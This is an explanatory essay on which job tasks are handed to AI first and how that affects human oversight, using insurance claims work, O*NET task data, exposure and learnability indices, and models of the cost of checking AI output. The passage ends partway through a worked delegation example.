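# Which tasks are handed to AI first, and where that leaves human oversight weak

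## Jobs as bundles of tasks, and what it means to watch a task

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and they forecast how a new technology will affect each task before drawing conclusions about the whole job. Researchers now use this method to predict which tasks people will hand to artificial intelligence (AI), and in what order. The order matters for oversight, the ways people notice and correct errors. If employers first hand over the tasks that nobody watches closely, mistakes could go unnoticed for a long time.

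When a policyholder reports a burst pipe, for example, someone at the insurer has to draft letters to the policyholder, enter the details of the loss into a database, summarise the file for colleagues, check whether the policy covers water damage, decide whether to pay and, if the policyholder objects to the amount, negotiate. In a small office one person might do all six tasks, but larger insurers tend to split them. O*NET OnLine's *Insurance Claims and Policy Processing Clerks*, an entry in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists the letters, the data entry and the coverage check. A separate entry, O*NET OnLine's *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators*, lists settling and negotiating claims. The median wage in 2024 was $76,790 for that occupation and $48,450 for the clerks. The division is loose even so, since adjusters at property and casualty insurers may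 do some or all of the clerk's work, according to the careers publisher Vault.

Insurers have already begun to divide the tasks within these jobs between AI and people. Allstate's chief executive said in January 2025 that the company's 15,000 customer service agents used AI to write emails about claims (Bloomberg Law, *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans*, 2025). At the home insurer Hippo, an AI agent takes the first report of a loss, while human adjusters keep the complex cases (Claims Journal, *Hippo Announces Rollout of AI-Driven Claims Workflow*, 2026). The Insurance Copilot at Allianz was designed for complex claims, but staff began using it for simple tasks such as drafting emails. At all three companies, asking which tasks AI takes over is more useful than asking whether it will replace claims clerks. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) give the general reason in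 *Who Delegates to AI?*. They find that tasks within one occupation differ so much in their exposure to AI that a single score for the job can hide which tasks are affected.

### From routine tasks to language tasks

Much of this method goes back to Autor, Levy and Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), which examined what tasks a computer could perform. They called a task routine if a machine could accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them down. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque were both non-routine by this definition, though most adults do them without much thought. Among office tasks, they classed record-keeping and calculation as routine, and expected computers to replace labour there. They classed legal writing, medical diagnosis and persuasion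 as non-routine, and expected computers to make the people doing them more productive.

Their model makes the mechanism explicit. Output is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β,

where L_R is routine labour, L_N is non-routine labour, C is computer capital and β lies between 0 and 1. Routine labour and computer capital simply add together, so a firm can swap one for the other, and the price of computing fixes the wage for routine work. When that price falls, firms buy more computing. Each hour of non-routine work then has more routine input behind it and yields more, which draws workers towards non-routine tasks.

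To test this, Autor and his co-authors paired US job descriptions with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, routine work declined and non-routine office work grew, mostly in the industries that computerised fastest. They estimated that these shifts could explain 60 per cent of the rise in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations whose names had stayed the same, which counting jobs would not have shown.

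Dividing jobs into tasks has held up better as a method than classing those tasks as routine or non-routine. AI now drafts modest pieces of legal writing, such as a letter explaining why an insurance policy excludes gradual leaks, without anyone having programmed the rules. Recent studies agree, according to Lee and colleagues, that earlier automation displaced routine work, while AI reaches cognitively demanding work. Forecasters have therefore continued to analyze jobs by task but replaced routineness with exposure scores, which rate how far AI could do, or already does, each task.

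*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) considers both the tasks that labour loses and those it gains. Automation takes tasks away from labour (the displacement effect), while new tasks that favour labour bring work back (the reinstatement effect). The paper attributes the slower employment growth of the preceding three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In the claims office, reading a letter that AI has drafted is arguably one of these new tasks. A forecast that counts only lost tasks will omit it, although the safety of the whole arrangement may depend on it.

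### What O*NET records and what it leaves out

Nearly all of this forecasting for the United States draws on O*NET. A National Academies panel knew of no close substitute as a source on what American workers do. The May 2026 release has 18,796 task statements, such as "Calculate amount of claim", according to the National Center for O*NET Development's *Data Dictionary* (2026). Most have three ratings, drawn largely from surveys of people in the occupation: whether the task is relevant to their job, how important it is, and how often they do it, on a seven-step scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". A task counts as core if at least 67 per cent find it relevant and its average importance is at least 3 out of 5. A later release, described in O*NET's *Task Ratings*, covers 911 occupations and uses the same three scales.

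None of the three measures scrutiny. O*NET has no task-level field for who checks the work, how often it goes wrong, how long it takes or how soon an error would be noticed. Its closest substitutes, the ratings of working conditions, apply only to whole occupations. For example, 65 per cent of the claims clerks surveyed called exactness extremely important, but that figure doesn't show whether exactness matters more in the data entry or in the coverage check. Anyone who wants to compare the order in which tasks are handed to AI with how closely people watch each task has to collect the data on oversight separately, from the people who do the work or from the employer's procedures.

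A smaller difficulty is that a single statement can combine two kinds of work. For example, an entry for clerks reads "Prepare insurance claim forms or related documents, and review them for completeness." AI may take over the preparation while a person keeps the reviewing.

### Execution and evaluation

*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) measures whether job tasks involve execution or evaluation. Execution means producing a first version of an output, such as drafting a report, entering data or carrying out a procedure. Evaluation means judging whether an output is correct and fit for use, as in auditing, diagnosing or approving. Gan had a language model score 19,265 O*NET statements from 0 to 100, where 35 or less counts as evaluation, 65 or more as execution, and anything between as mixed.

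The split between execution and evaluation differs from the older one between routine and non-routine tasks. Execution can be non-routine, as in complex surgery, and evaluation can be routine, as when someone checks a document against a fixed standard.

The scores are better for comparing groups of tasks than for judging a single task. When four people scored a random sample of 200 statements without seeing the model's answers, the model's scores correlated strongly with their average (0.81). But any two raters differed by 24 points on average, enough to move a task from one category to the next. A manager who splits a real job into tasks can expect similar disagreement.

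Two of the clerk's six tasks, drafting letters and entering data, are plainly execution. Summarising a file is mostly execution, but it takes some judgement about what to leave out. Checking coverage and deciding claims are evaluation, and negotiating a dispute mixes the two.

An evaluation task is not watched just because it involves judging something. Oversight depends on what other people do about the task. A clerk who checks coverage is judging the claim, and if the clerk misreads an exclusion, the judgement itself is wrong and someone or something else has to catch it.

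### Four kinds of oversight

The O*NET OnLine entry for adjusters contains an example of each main kind of oversight. One kind is approval, which comes before an action takes effect. Adjusters pay claims "within designated authority level", so someone else must approve a larger payment before it is made. Approval can stop an error completely, but everyone has to wait for it.

Monitoring happens during the work. Some people in this occupation supervise adjusters to make sure they follow proper methods, for instance by sitting in on an interview with a claimant. This can expose a bad method even when the result looks fine. Review happens afterwards, when an examiner checks whether the payments on settled claims followed company practice. By then the insurer has already paid, though it may recover some of the money. Review also reveals runs of similar mistakes, which are seldom visible from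 a single case.

Feedback from results requires no inspector. For example, an overpayment may turn up in the accounts, or a claimant may contest a refusal in court. Its weakness is the feedback delay, the time between an action and a result that shows whether it was right. For a disputed claim, this can be months or years. Feedback is also lopsided, because claimants have reason to complain about being paid too little but not about being paid too much.

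Checking, meaning a person examining a particular output or action, is only part of watching a task. A claims department that checks very little can still learn about many of its errors from phone complaints, if the errors are the kind that make people angry.

### Three meanings of "watched least"

The claim that AI first takes over the tasks people watch least could refer to any of three things. Past scrutiny is how closely anyone watched the task when a person did it. Difficulty of checking is the time, skill and waiting needed to find out whether an output is right. The checked share is the fraction of AI outputs that somebody or something examines before anyone relies on them.

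The table applies the first two to the clerk's tasks. Its entries are informed guesses about an insurer with ordinary controls, and a real insurer should replace them with its own. The checked share has no column because it depends on what the employer decides after the handover.

| Task | Past scrutiny | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | Little, unless a supervisor signs them | The letter and the main facts of the claim |
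| Entering data | Automatic error messages, occasional review | The original form |
| Summarising files | Little | The whole file |
| Checking coverage | Review of a sample | The policy, the facts and some training |
| Deciding claims | Approval above a set amount, later review | All the evidence, and judgement on which examiners may differ |
| Negotiating disputes | Approval of the settlement; few people hear the talks | A record of the talks, and a guess at what else the claimant would have accepted |

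Letters and summaries have received similar scrutiny in the past, but summaries take far more work to check. An agent who knows the claim can read a letter in a minute. To find out what a summary has left out, a checker must read the file, which is most of the work the summary was meant to save. Claims decisions get a good deal of scrutiny and also take a lot of work to check. Ranking tasks by past scrutiny may therefore give a very different order from ranking them by the effort needed to check them, and evidence about either is weak evidence about the other.

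There can also be a harmless reason why a task was rarely checked in the past. Perhaps nobody reread the clerk's letters because the clerk had handled the claim from the start and would have noticed a date of loss that fell before the policy began. The person doing the task helped catch errors, though no procedure recorded this, and that protection can disappear when the task is handed to AI.

A formula in Gan shows how the cost to check bears on the checked share:

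φ = min{1, m + (1 − m) × V / (κG)}.

Here φ is the checked share and m is the share of the checking that software can do mechanically. V is the human capacity available for checking, κ is the amount of that capacity each output uses, and G is the number of outputs. If software can handle a fifth of the checking and people have capacity for half of the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. If the number of outputs then doubles, the checked share falls to 0.4, though no single output has become harder to check. The formula has no term for past scrutiny, which can affect the result only through V, since an insurer that never reviewed its letters will have nobody assigned to review them. The formula also doesn't distinguish a glance from a careful reading.

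Allstate's emails show how much the meanings of "watched" can differ. In *Allstate Is Demanding We Delete These Quotes by Its Exec*, Tangermann quotes the company's chief information officer as saying that claim agents still check the AI's emails for accuracy but no longer write them. *Our insurance AI is nicer than our agents, Allstate says*, from InvestmentNews, reports about 50,000 messages a day for 23,000 representatives. That is roughly two messages each, so people could feasibly read every one. Allstate's press office later called the original newspaper report flawed, which leaves some doubt about the details. If agents used to send their own emails without a second reader, this task had little scrutiny in the past, is easy to check, and now has nearly all of its output checked. People could cite it as proof that AI takes unwatched work first, or as proof of the opposite, depending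 on which meaning they used.

The three meanings also call for different remedies. Where early handovers had little past scrutiny, the employer may need to build controls that never existed. If their outputs take a lot of work to check, adding reviewers will help less than the employer might expect, because each one gets through so little. A low checked share arises only after the handover. It may be a result of delegation, as output outgrows the people available to read it, and on its own it is not evidence of why the employer chose that task first.

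## Ranking tasks by what AI can do and learn

To forecast the order in which AI will take over tasks, researchers write a scoring rubric, have people or language models apply it to the task statements in O*NET, and rank the tasks by score. The best-known rubric measures how much time AI could save on a task with the technology available at the time. A newer one measures how easily a developer could train AI to do the task. The two rubrics give similar scores for dishwashers but quite different ones for editors, and the tasks on which they differ include many whose output is hard to check.

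### Could AI halve the time?

Most forecasts in 2023 and 2024 started from a rubric that *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) applied to the whole US economy. Raters judged whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs for a task at equal quality. They labelled the task E0 if it could not, E1 if the model could do so on its own, and E2 if the model would need extra software built around it. Drafting a letter to a policyholder would probably be E1. Summarising a claim file might be E2, because software would first have to gather the file from several systems.

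The paper then combines the labels into three scores. α counts only E1 tasks, β adds E2 tasks at half weight, and ζ adds them at full weight. A job with ten equally weighted tasks, two of them E1 and four E2, would have an α of 0.2, a β of 0.4 and a ζ of 0.6. Across all tasks, the human raters' labels gave an average α of 0.15, β of 0.31 and ζ of 0.47, so about two-thirds of the tasks they considered exposed depended on additional software.

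"Equal quality" here means that a third party, usually the recipient, would not notice or care that a language model had helped. That test is reasonable for a letter but weaker for a file summary, because a colleague who relies on the summary instead of reading the file won't notice a missing fact. A task could thus score high partly because its recipient is badly placed to spot errors. That would be one way for poorly watched tasks to come early in the ranking, although Eloundou and colleagues did not test for it.

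The rubric ranks the tasks within one job only coarsely. It has just three labels, so a clerk's letter-writing and data entry may well get the same one. The paper acknowledges that the 50 per cent threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and the raters knew language models well but mostly didn't know the occupations. The paper also doesn't forecast when anyone will adopt the technology. Its only link between a task's score and the order of adoption is an expectation that adoption will be fastest where the productivity gain is considerable.

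The labels also age. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, split the O*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks and had three language models rate each one at four stages of AI capability. A task's score at each stage is

E = ⅓ × [A + B + (100 − C)],

where A is the percentage of the task's time AI could save, B is the percentage it could complete without a person, and C is the percentage on which people keep an advantage because the work needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or tacit judgement. A task with values of 80, 60 and 30 would score 70. Between the stage of the first chatbots and that of AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal, the share of tasks scoring 50 or more rose from 8 to 41 per cent. A 2023 ranking may still have the order roughly right, but any line drawn through it between "exposed" and "safe"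 is out of date.

Splitting also helps with O*NET statements that combine different kinds of work. The paper's example is preparing a tax return. AI might compute the income well but still have no legal authority to sign the return.

### How easily could AI learn the task?

Much of AI's recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning. A developer has a model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This requires a setting where the model can practise and a way to score its output. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) presents an index of how feasible such training is for each of 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations.

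Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, scored each task separately. It was given the occupation's title because the same task can involve different work in different jobs. To "prepare reports", a statistical assistant formats tables, while a chief sustainability officer weighs the views of many interested parties. The model first checked whether the task inherently requires a body. If so, the task scored zero, because the index covers training in software, not robotics. The model gave every other task a whole-number score from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions.

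The table defines both ends of each scale. Its last two columns show the rubric applied by hand to two tasks from the claims office. These judgements are illustrative and do not come from the published index.

| Dimension | A score of 1 | A score of 10 | Entering claim details | Negotiating a disputed claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Rare experts disagree, with nothing to inspect | A program can settle whether the answer is right | 9 | 3 |
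| Simulation | Needs live markets or real people with something at stake | Already digital and very cheap to copy | 9 | 3 |
| Observability | Critical information is tacit or physical | All the information is in digital form | 9 | 4 |
| Variability | Every instance is unique | All instances have the same structure | 7 | 3 |
| Decision depth | Dozens of decisions, each depending on earlier ones | One input, one output | 9 | 3 |
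| Feedback | Rare, late and only about the whole | Immediate and specific to each step | 8 | 3 |
| Tool access | Complicated proprietary screens | Plain text, code or a machine interface | 7 | 6 |
| Output | Nothing tangible; quality lies in the process | A self-contained product to grade | 10 | 5 |

Data entry scores well because a developer can run the model on old claim forms, compare its entries with the correct ones field by field, and repeat this easily. Odd formats and bad handwriting keep the task's variability score below 10. Negotiation requires another party with money at stake, and a simulated claimant may not behave like a real one. A developer can inspect the final settlement but can't tell from its terms whether the claimant would have accepted less.

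To get from these scores to the index, take their mean, subtract 1, divide by 9 and multiply by 100:

RL = (S̄ − 1) / 9 × 100,

where S̄ is the mean of the eight scores. The subtraction and division stretch the 1-to-10 scale so that it runs from 0 to 100. Data entry has a total of 68, hence a mean of 8.5 and an index of 83. Negotiation has a total of 30, a mean of 3.75 and an index of 31. The average for tasks that don't need a body is 52.

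A one-point change on one dimension moves the index by about 1.4 points. Disagreement over individual scores would almost never close the 52-point gap between these two tasks, but a second scorer could close a five-point gap by differing by one point on each of four dimensions.

Because the index is a plain mean, a task can rank high despite a very low score on one dimension. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink call simulation a prerequisite, without which training is impractical, yet a task that scored 1 on simulation and 10 on everything else would still have an index of 87.5. Such tasks are probably rare, because most of the dimensions rise and fall together, and a single factor accounts for 69 per cent of the variation in the scores. Tool access is the main exception. Someone ranking the tasks of a real role should still look at each task's lowest score as well as its mean, since one missing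 condition may be enough to block training.

The paper scores an occupation by averaging the scores of its tasks, weighting each by its O*NET importance rating. If data entry had an importance of 4 and negotiation an importance of 2, a job made up of those two tasks would score 66, against 57 without weights. Across real occupations the weights hardly matter, and the weighted and unweighted scores correlate at 0.9995. The weights don't affect the ranking of tasks within a job.

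### What the index puts first

Data entry keyers rank first, with an average score of 76, just ahead of proofreaders and payroll clerks. Insurance claims and policy processing clerks are ninth, at 70. By broad group, computing and mathematical occupations average 56 and office support 53, while construction averages 8. The physical test accounts for much of this spread. Of all scored tasks, 43.9 per cent need a body and so score zero, and 47 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, consist entirely of such tasks.

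Exposure averages 37.0 in entry-level positions, 42.9 in mid-level positions and 34.2 among executives. The pattern by pay is similar, with a peak in the eighth of ten wage bands. The paper gives every position the average score of its occupation, so a trainee adjuster and a senior one have the same score. The differences by seniority therefore reflect the mix of occupations at each level, and cannot show whether mid-level staff do the most learnable work within their teams.

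### Why a clear measure of success speeds learning

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) draws a related distinction between tasks that are easy and hard for AI to learn. Easy tasks, such as boiling an egg, have an objective measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome. In hard tasks, such as working out the cause of a persistent cough, the right action depends heavily on context and there is no objective measure of success. AI then has to learn these tasks largely from what human decision-makers did in similar cases, which limits how far it can improve on them.

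Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, offer a mechanism for the timing. In their model, doing a task produces data about it, and data makes machines better at it. Leaving aside any help from other tasks' data, the productivity of capital (here, AI) in task i is

ψ_i = f_i × D_i^η,

where D_i is the stock of data from the task and η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra data loses its value. The factor f_i varies from task to task. Firms automate the task once a unit of output costs less from a machine than from a worker. With η at 0.5, a task whose f_i is half as large needs four times as much data to reach the same productivity. If both tasks produce data at the same pace, the second could wait much longer.

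According to the paper, f_i can be read as the rate at which a unit of work yields useful training data. It would be high for tasks that are easy to verify and low for long procedures with few signals of success. This interpretation makes sense, but Farboodi and colleagues do not measure f_i for any task. Tasks might also be handed to AI in a different order because, in their model, data from one task can help with another, as when practice at writing emails helps with advertising copy. A task with no clear measure of success may therefore be handed over early if it resembles one for which data is plentiful.

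Language models, for example, could draft letters refusing claims before developers had trained them on claims work, because they had learned from vast amounts of human writing. They could do this even though no program can settle whether such a letter is tactful. AI can learn to produce a usable draft by imitation, without any measure of success. Practice against a reliable score can improve its work further and, as Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink point out, allow it to surpass the best human workers.

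The line between easy and hard tasks can also move. Developers can break a matter of judgement into points that a person or another model can check. For the refusal letter, these might be whether it names the right exclusion, gives the correct date of loss and explains how to appeal. Training can then improve all three, but it may do little for a quality nobody listed, such as whether an anxious policyholder would understand the letter.

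These dimensions bear on the worry that AI first takes over the tasks people watch least. Two of them, verification and output, roughly measure how hard a task is to check. If learnability decides the order, the first tasks handed to AI should therefore tend to be fairly easy to check. This is only partly reassuring, because a developer training a model on old claim forms already has the right answers, while an insurer processing a new form does not. Someone must compare the model's entry with the original or trust it. Also, none of the eight dimensions measures how closely anyone watched the task when a person did it.

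### Where the rankings disagree

The two approaches agree mostly on physical work, which scores low on both, so a forecast for office work depends heavily on which rubric is used. Across all occupations, the reinforcement learning index has a correlation of 0.91 with the β measure of Eloundou and colleagues, as labelled by GPT-4. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only the tasks that don't need a body, the correlation fell to 0.38, and with the human-labelled version of β it was −0.10.

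Power plant operators score low for time saved by a language model and high for learnability. They produce little text, so a chatbot can't save them much time. But their instruments show immediately whether an action succeeded, and they choose from a limited set of actions, which suits reinforcement learning. Railroad conductors and gas plant operators show the same pattern. Marriage and family therapists do too, which is less plausible, but they are only a few points above the median for learnability. Sorting occupations into "high" and "low" at the median can exaggerate small differences.

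Chief executives have the opposite profile, with high exposure and low learnability. A language model can save them time on speeches, memos and analysis, but training one to do their job is hard because people dispute what counts as success and no simulation captures a company with its rivals and staff. Microbiologists also have this profile, but in their case it is because their laboratory work fails the physical test.

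With physical tasks excluded, the occupations with high exposure and low learnability are mostly in research, engineering and writing, and include editors. AI saves time on this work, but the output is hard to verify or the setting is hard to simulate. These tasks matter most for oversight. Employers will hand over much of this work early, with errors that are hard to find, if they delegate whatever saves time, but late if they wait until AI has learned to do it reliably. Early handover seems more likely for drafts and summaries, since an employee with a chatbot can delegate those today without waiting for anyone to build a training environment.

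One response to such disagreement is to average. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared six earlier sets of projections with one of their own, found marked differences, and averaged five of the seven to advise people choosing careers. Averaging is a sensible hedge for a student who has to pick one occupation, but it is less helpful for ordering the tasks in a role, because a task that scores high on time saved and low on learnability would land in the middle, next to tasks that are moderate on both. It is better to keep the two scores separate and look closely at the tasks where they differ most.

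### How much depends on the model doing the scoring

Language models now produce many of these scores, and the choice of model can change the results. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 apply the Eloundou rubric to the same tasks. Pairs of models agreed on only 57 to 73 per cent of the labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. When the researchers used these scores to estimate AI's effect on local labour markets, the estimate ranged from significantly negative to insignificantly positive, depending on the model.

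Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that the three researchers call it circular to use AI to measure exposure to AI, and recommend reporting results from several models. Human ratings are imperfect too. In the data of Eloundou and colleagues, people gave medical transcriptionists an exposure score of 0.23, while GPT-4 gave them 0.87.

The reinforcement learning index looks steadier. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, and found correlations between models of 0.87 to 0.90 for tasks and about 0.97 for occupations. The form of the rubric may be part of the reason. Under the older rubric, a model that expects AI to save 45 per cent of the time and a model that expects 55 per cent give different labels. The reinforcement learning index is a mean of eight scores, so a small disagreement changes it only a little. But the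 correlations include physical tasks, on which the models rarely differ. The models could agree that dishwashing needs hands and still rank a clerk's tasks differently, and the comparison with β has already shown how much physical work can inflate a correlation.

For a ranking, the order of the scores matters more than their level. GLM-5.3 gave digital tasks an average score of 60, while the other two models each gave 52, but it ranked tasks in much the same order as they did. Dominski and colleagues likewise found that their three models gave different estimates of how much AI can do but very similar rankings of which tasks it does best. The instability that Yin and colleagues documented therefore most weakens claims such as "half of all tasks are exposed", but it also makes rankings less reliable, particularly for tasks that rank close together. Someone scoring a real role should use at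 least two models, ask a person who does the job to correct the results, and treat tasks as tied when the models rank them differently.

### What a score cannot predict

Even a perfect score on the reinforcement learning index would show only that AI could learn a task. Whether employers automate it also depends on costs, wages, law and habit, none of which the index includes. Building a training environment is a fixed cost, so it pays off only if many people perform the task. Some of the most learnable work is also poorly paid, which reduces the saving from automating it. The law may require a human operator at a power plant long after AI could run it.

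Exposure also doesn't show what will happen to the people doing the work. Dominski and colleagues found no significant fall in total employment between 2023 and 2026 in occupations whose exposure rose more, though those occupations did employ fewer workers under 30. When a clerk's work has a high exposure score, AI may replace the clerk, the clerk may handle more claims, or the insurer may cut the price of a policy and sell more of them.

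The older measures of AI exposure track fairly well the share of workers in each occupation who report using AI. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* therefore goes too far in claiming that nobody can know whether current estimates are correct because there is no evidence yet to compare them with. Its criticism is fair for the reinforcement learning index, whose paper leaves a comparison with actual adoption to future work.

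The scores' most important omission for oversight is what happens after AI produces an output. Data entry scores 83 whether a wrong date of loss delays a payment by a day or voids a family's cover. The score also doesn't reflect whether the insurer checks every entry against the original form or none of them, or what either approach would cost.

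## Adding the cost of doing and the cost of checking

A ranking by capability shows what AI could do, but an employer must also pay someone to check the result or accept the risk of not checking. The cost of checking can reverse the order in which tasks are handed over. Suppose AI writes claim letters and file summaries equally well. A clerk needs 10 minutes to write a letter and 30 to summarise a file. Reading the AI's letter takes 1 minute, but checking its summary against the file takes 25. If the clerk checks everything, AI saves 9 minutes per letter and 5 per summary, so letters should go first. Summaries should go first if the clerk checks nothing, because AI then saves the full 30 minutes on each summary and 10 on each letter.

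AI is equally capable in both cases. The order in which tasks are handed over depends on whether anyone checks the work, and the clerk who doesn't check starts with the task whose errors are harder to find. Economists have begun to include the costs of both doing and checking in their models. The predictions depend heavily on who decides whether to check and who bears the loss from a mistake.

### Two costs and four zones

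Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The cost to automate is

c_A = H / (K × (A + P)),

where H measures how complicated the task is, roughly how many things someone would have to measure to get it right. K is computing power, A is public knowledge, and P is knowledge that a firm keeps to itself, such as an insurer's old claim files. When computing power doubles, the cost of automating every task halves.

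The cost to check is

c_H = w × t / S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the feedback delay and S is the expert's experience. The delay is milliseconds for an error that a compiler reports and years for a venture capital investment. Experience divides the delay because a seasoned expert can often foresee how a piece of work will turn out. Take a claims examiner who earns $50 an hour and has 10 units of experience, on an arbitrary scale. If an error would come to light after 20 working hours, checking costs 50 × 20 / 10, or $100. If it would take a working year of 2,000 hours, as with a refusal that ends in court, checking costs $10,000.

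AI does a task more cheaply than a person if c_A is below the wage. Checking is affordable if c_H is below a budget B, the most an employer would pay to check the output. These two tests sort tasks into the four zones in the table. The insurance examples are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| Zone | Cost to automate | Cost to check | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Low | Affordable | Entering claim details |
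| Runaway risk | Low | Unaffordable | Refusing a claim that may go to court |
| Human artisan | High | Affordable | Finding and fixing the burst pipe |
| Pure tacit | High | Unaffordable | Negotiating a disputed settlement |

Suppose a job has ten tasks, of which AI can do six more cheaply than a person and people can afford to check five. If three tasks meet both conditions, then three are in the safe zone, three are in the runaway zone and two are in each of the others. Catalini and colleagues summarise the danger with a "measurability gap", the share of tasks AI can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to check. Here the gap is 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.1, although 0.3 of the tasks are in the runaway zone. The gap is smaller because it also subtracts the two tasks that people can afford to check but AI can't do cheaply. They acknowledge that the gap can mislead in this way, so someone applying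 the framework to a real role should count the tasks in the runaway zone directly.

The zones also change over time. Cheaper computing brings more tasks within AI's reach, but nothing comparable lowers the cost of an expert's time. If fewer juniors gain experience, S falls and checking becomes more expensive too. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the runaway zone to grow unless someone invests in faster feedback, better tools for checkers or more training.

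### Would firms use AI where they cannot afford to check it?

The paper claims that firms will use AI in the runaway zone anyway. A firm that skips the checking keeps the savings, while customers and the public bear much of the harm. How much a firm will pay for checking depends on what an error costs the firm itself. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire expert checkers in healthcare, finance and defence, where failure is expensive for them, and to do without where the harm is spread across many people and enforcement is weak. For example, if an insurer underpaid a thousand policyholders by $20 each, few would notice or sue. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that Catalini also doubts that calls to limit AI to assisting people will survive competitive pressure.

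This is plausible, but the model's deployment rule is too simple to establish it. The rule compares AI's cost with a wage and ignores how often AI is wrong. A firm that expects to pay for AI's mistakes would subtract that expense from the savings, and might leave the task with a person even though AI is cheaper. In the model, heavier liability raises the checking budget and so moves tasks from the runaway zone to the safe one, but a real firm might respond by not handing over the task at all. The paper recommends that firms and governments cap the use of AI when too much of its output goes unchecked, but this recommendation doesn't describe what they will do by default.

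The paper also gives two accounts of the order in which AI takes over tasks. In its equations, tasks pass to AI in order of the cost to automate, and the cost to check determines only whether the result is safe. According to its introduction, however, chat, images and short pieces of code came first because people could check them in seconds. Both accounts could be right at different times, if firms start with tasks they can easily check and then move on to harder-to-check ones under pressure from rivals. In that case, the record of early adoption would look reassuring but be a poor guide to what comes next.

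### Is waiting a cost of checking?

The cost to check rises in proportion to the feedback delay, though most managers wouldn't count the delay as a cost of checking. An examiner might review the refused claim in an hour for $50, yet the formula gives $10,000. Catalini and colleagues defend the larger figure because, in their view, an employer who pays for a check is paying someone to answer for the outcome for as long as an error could stay hidden.

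Liability is a real cost, but this formula measures it badly. It multiplies the delay by the checker's wage, so it assigns the same checking cost to a $500 refusal and a $500,000 refusal if both errors would surface after a year. An insurer would price the same risk based on how likely the error is and how much it would cost.

Delay matters when AI repeats a mistake. Suppose an insurer's AI handles 100 claims a day and wrongly refuses one of them. The insurer will have one refusal to correct if complaints arrive the next day, and 250 if they arrive after 250 working days. The cost of these mistakes grows with the delay, as the formula implies, but it also grows with the number of claims and does not depend on the examiner's wage.

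The formula underestimates the effort of checking some tasks. The information needed to check a file summary is already in the file, so the feedback delay is zero and the formula, read literally, puts the effort of checking at zero. The check still takes the clerk 25 minutes. A refusal letter, by contrast, can be quick to inspect but slow to prove wrong. Anyone scoring a real role should therefore record inspection time and feedback delay separately.

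Dividing by experience is doubtful too. People learn to foresee results by seeing many of them, so experience may help least where results take years to appear. Experienced people also charge more. If wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, an examiner with four times the experience earns eight times as much, and even after dividing by four, the check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues assume a steep pay scale like this one when they argue that expert work could become too expensive to check. Their conclusion depends on that assumption, because if wages rose only with the square root of experience, the same examiner's check would cost half as much as the less experienced examiner's.

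These objections don't undermine the four zones, which need only some measure of the cost of checking. They do change which tasks belong in the runaway zone. On the paper's measure, that zone contains mostly decisions whose results take years to appear. Counting inspection time would add long summaries and other work whose errors someone could find today, but only through checking that few employers would pay for.

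### When the worker decides whether to check

Catalini and colleagues treat checking as something a firm buys. In many offices, an employee using a chatbot under a deadline decides whether to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice. The employee can do the task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it and pass the result on unchecked. If a check reveals an error, the employee redoes the task by hand. The employer sees only how the task turns out.

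In the paper's default example, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and AI 65 per cent. The worker gains 8 points from success and loses 6 from failure, a difference of 14. For the employer, the difference is 26. The employer also bears 30 per cent of the points the worker's effort uses up, and running AI uses none. Suppose doing the task by hand takes this worker 2.5 points of effort, the middle of the range in the example.

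Delegating without checking saves the worker those 2.5 points. It also lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, so the worker loses 0.1 × 14, or 1.4, and gains 1.1 overall. The employer loses 0.1 × 26, or 2.6, and recovers only 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75, for a net loss of 1.85. The worker in this example knows exactly how reliable AI is and is not unusually lazy. The employer's loss arises because the worker keeps most of the saving in effort and bears only part of the loss from failure.

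Checking can repair this, depending on how good the worker is at it. The share of AI's errors that the worker catches is

F = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2Rs),

where s is the effort spent on checking, from 0 to 1, and R is the worker's checking reliability, also from 0 to 1 in this example. Each extra unit of effort catches fewer errors than the one before. Compared with doing the task by hand, delegation then changes the two sides' positions by

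worker: 2.8F − s + 1.10

employer: 6.56F − 0.3s − 1.85.

The 2.8 points come from the 35 per cent of cases in which AI fails. A worker who catches a failure can redo the task, with a 75 per cent chance of earning back 14 points. That chance is worth 10.5 points, and subtracting the 2.5-point cost of redoing the task leaves 8. Multiplying 8 by 0.35 gives 2.8.

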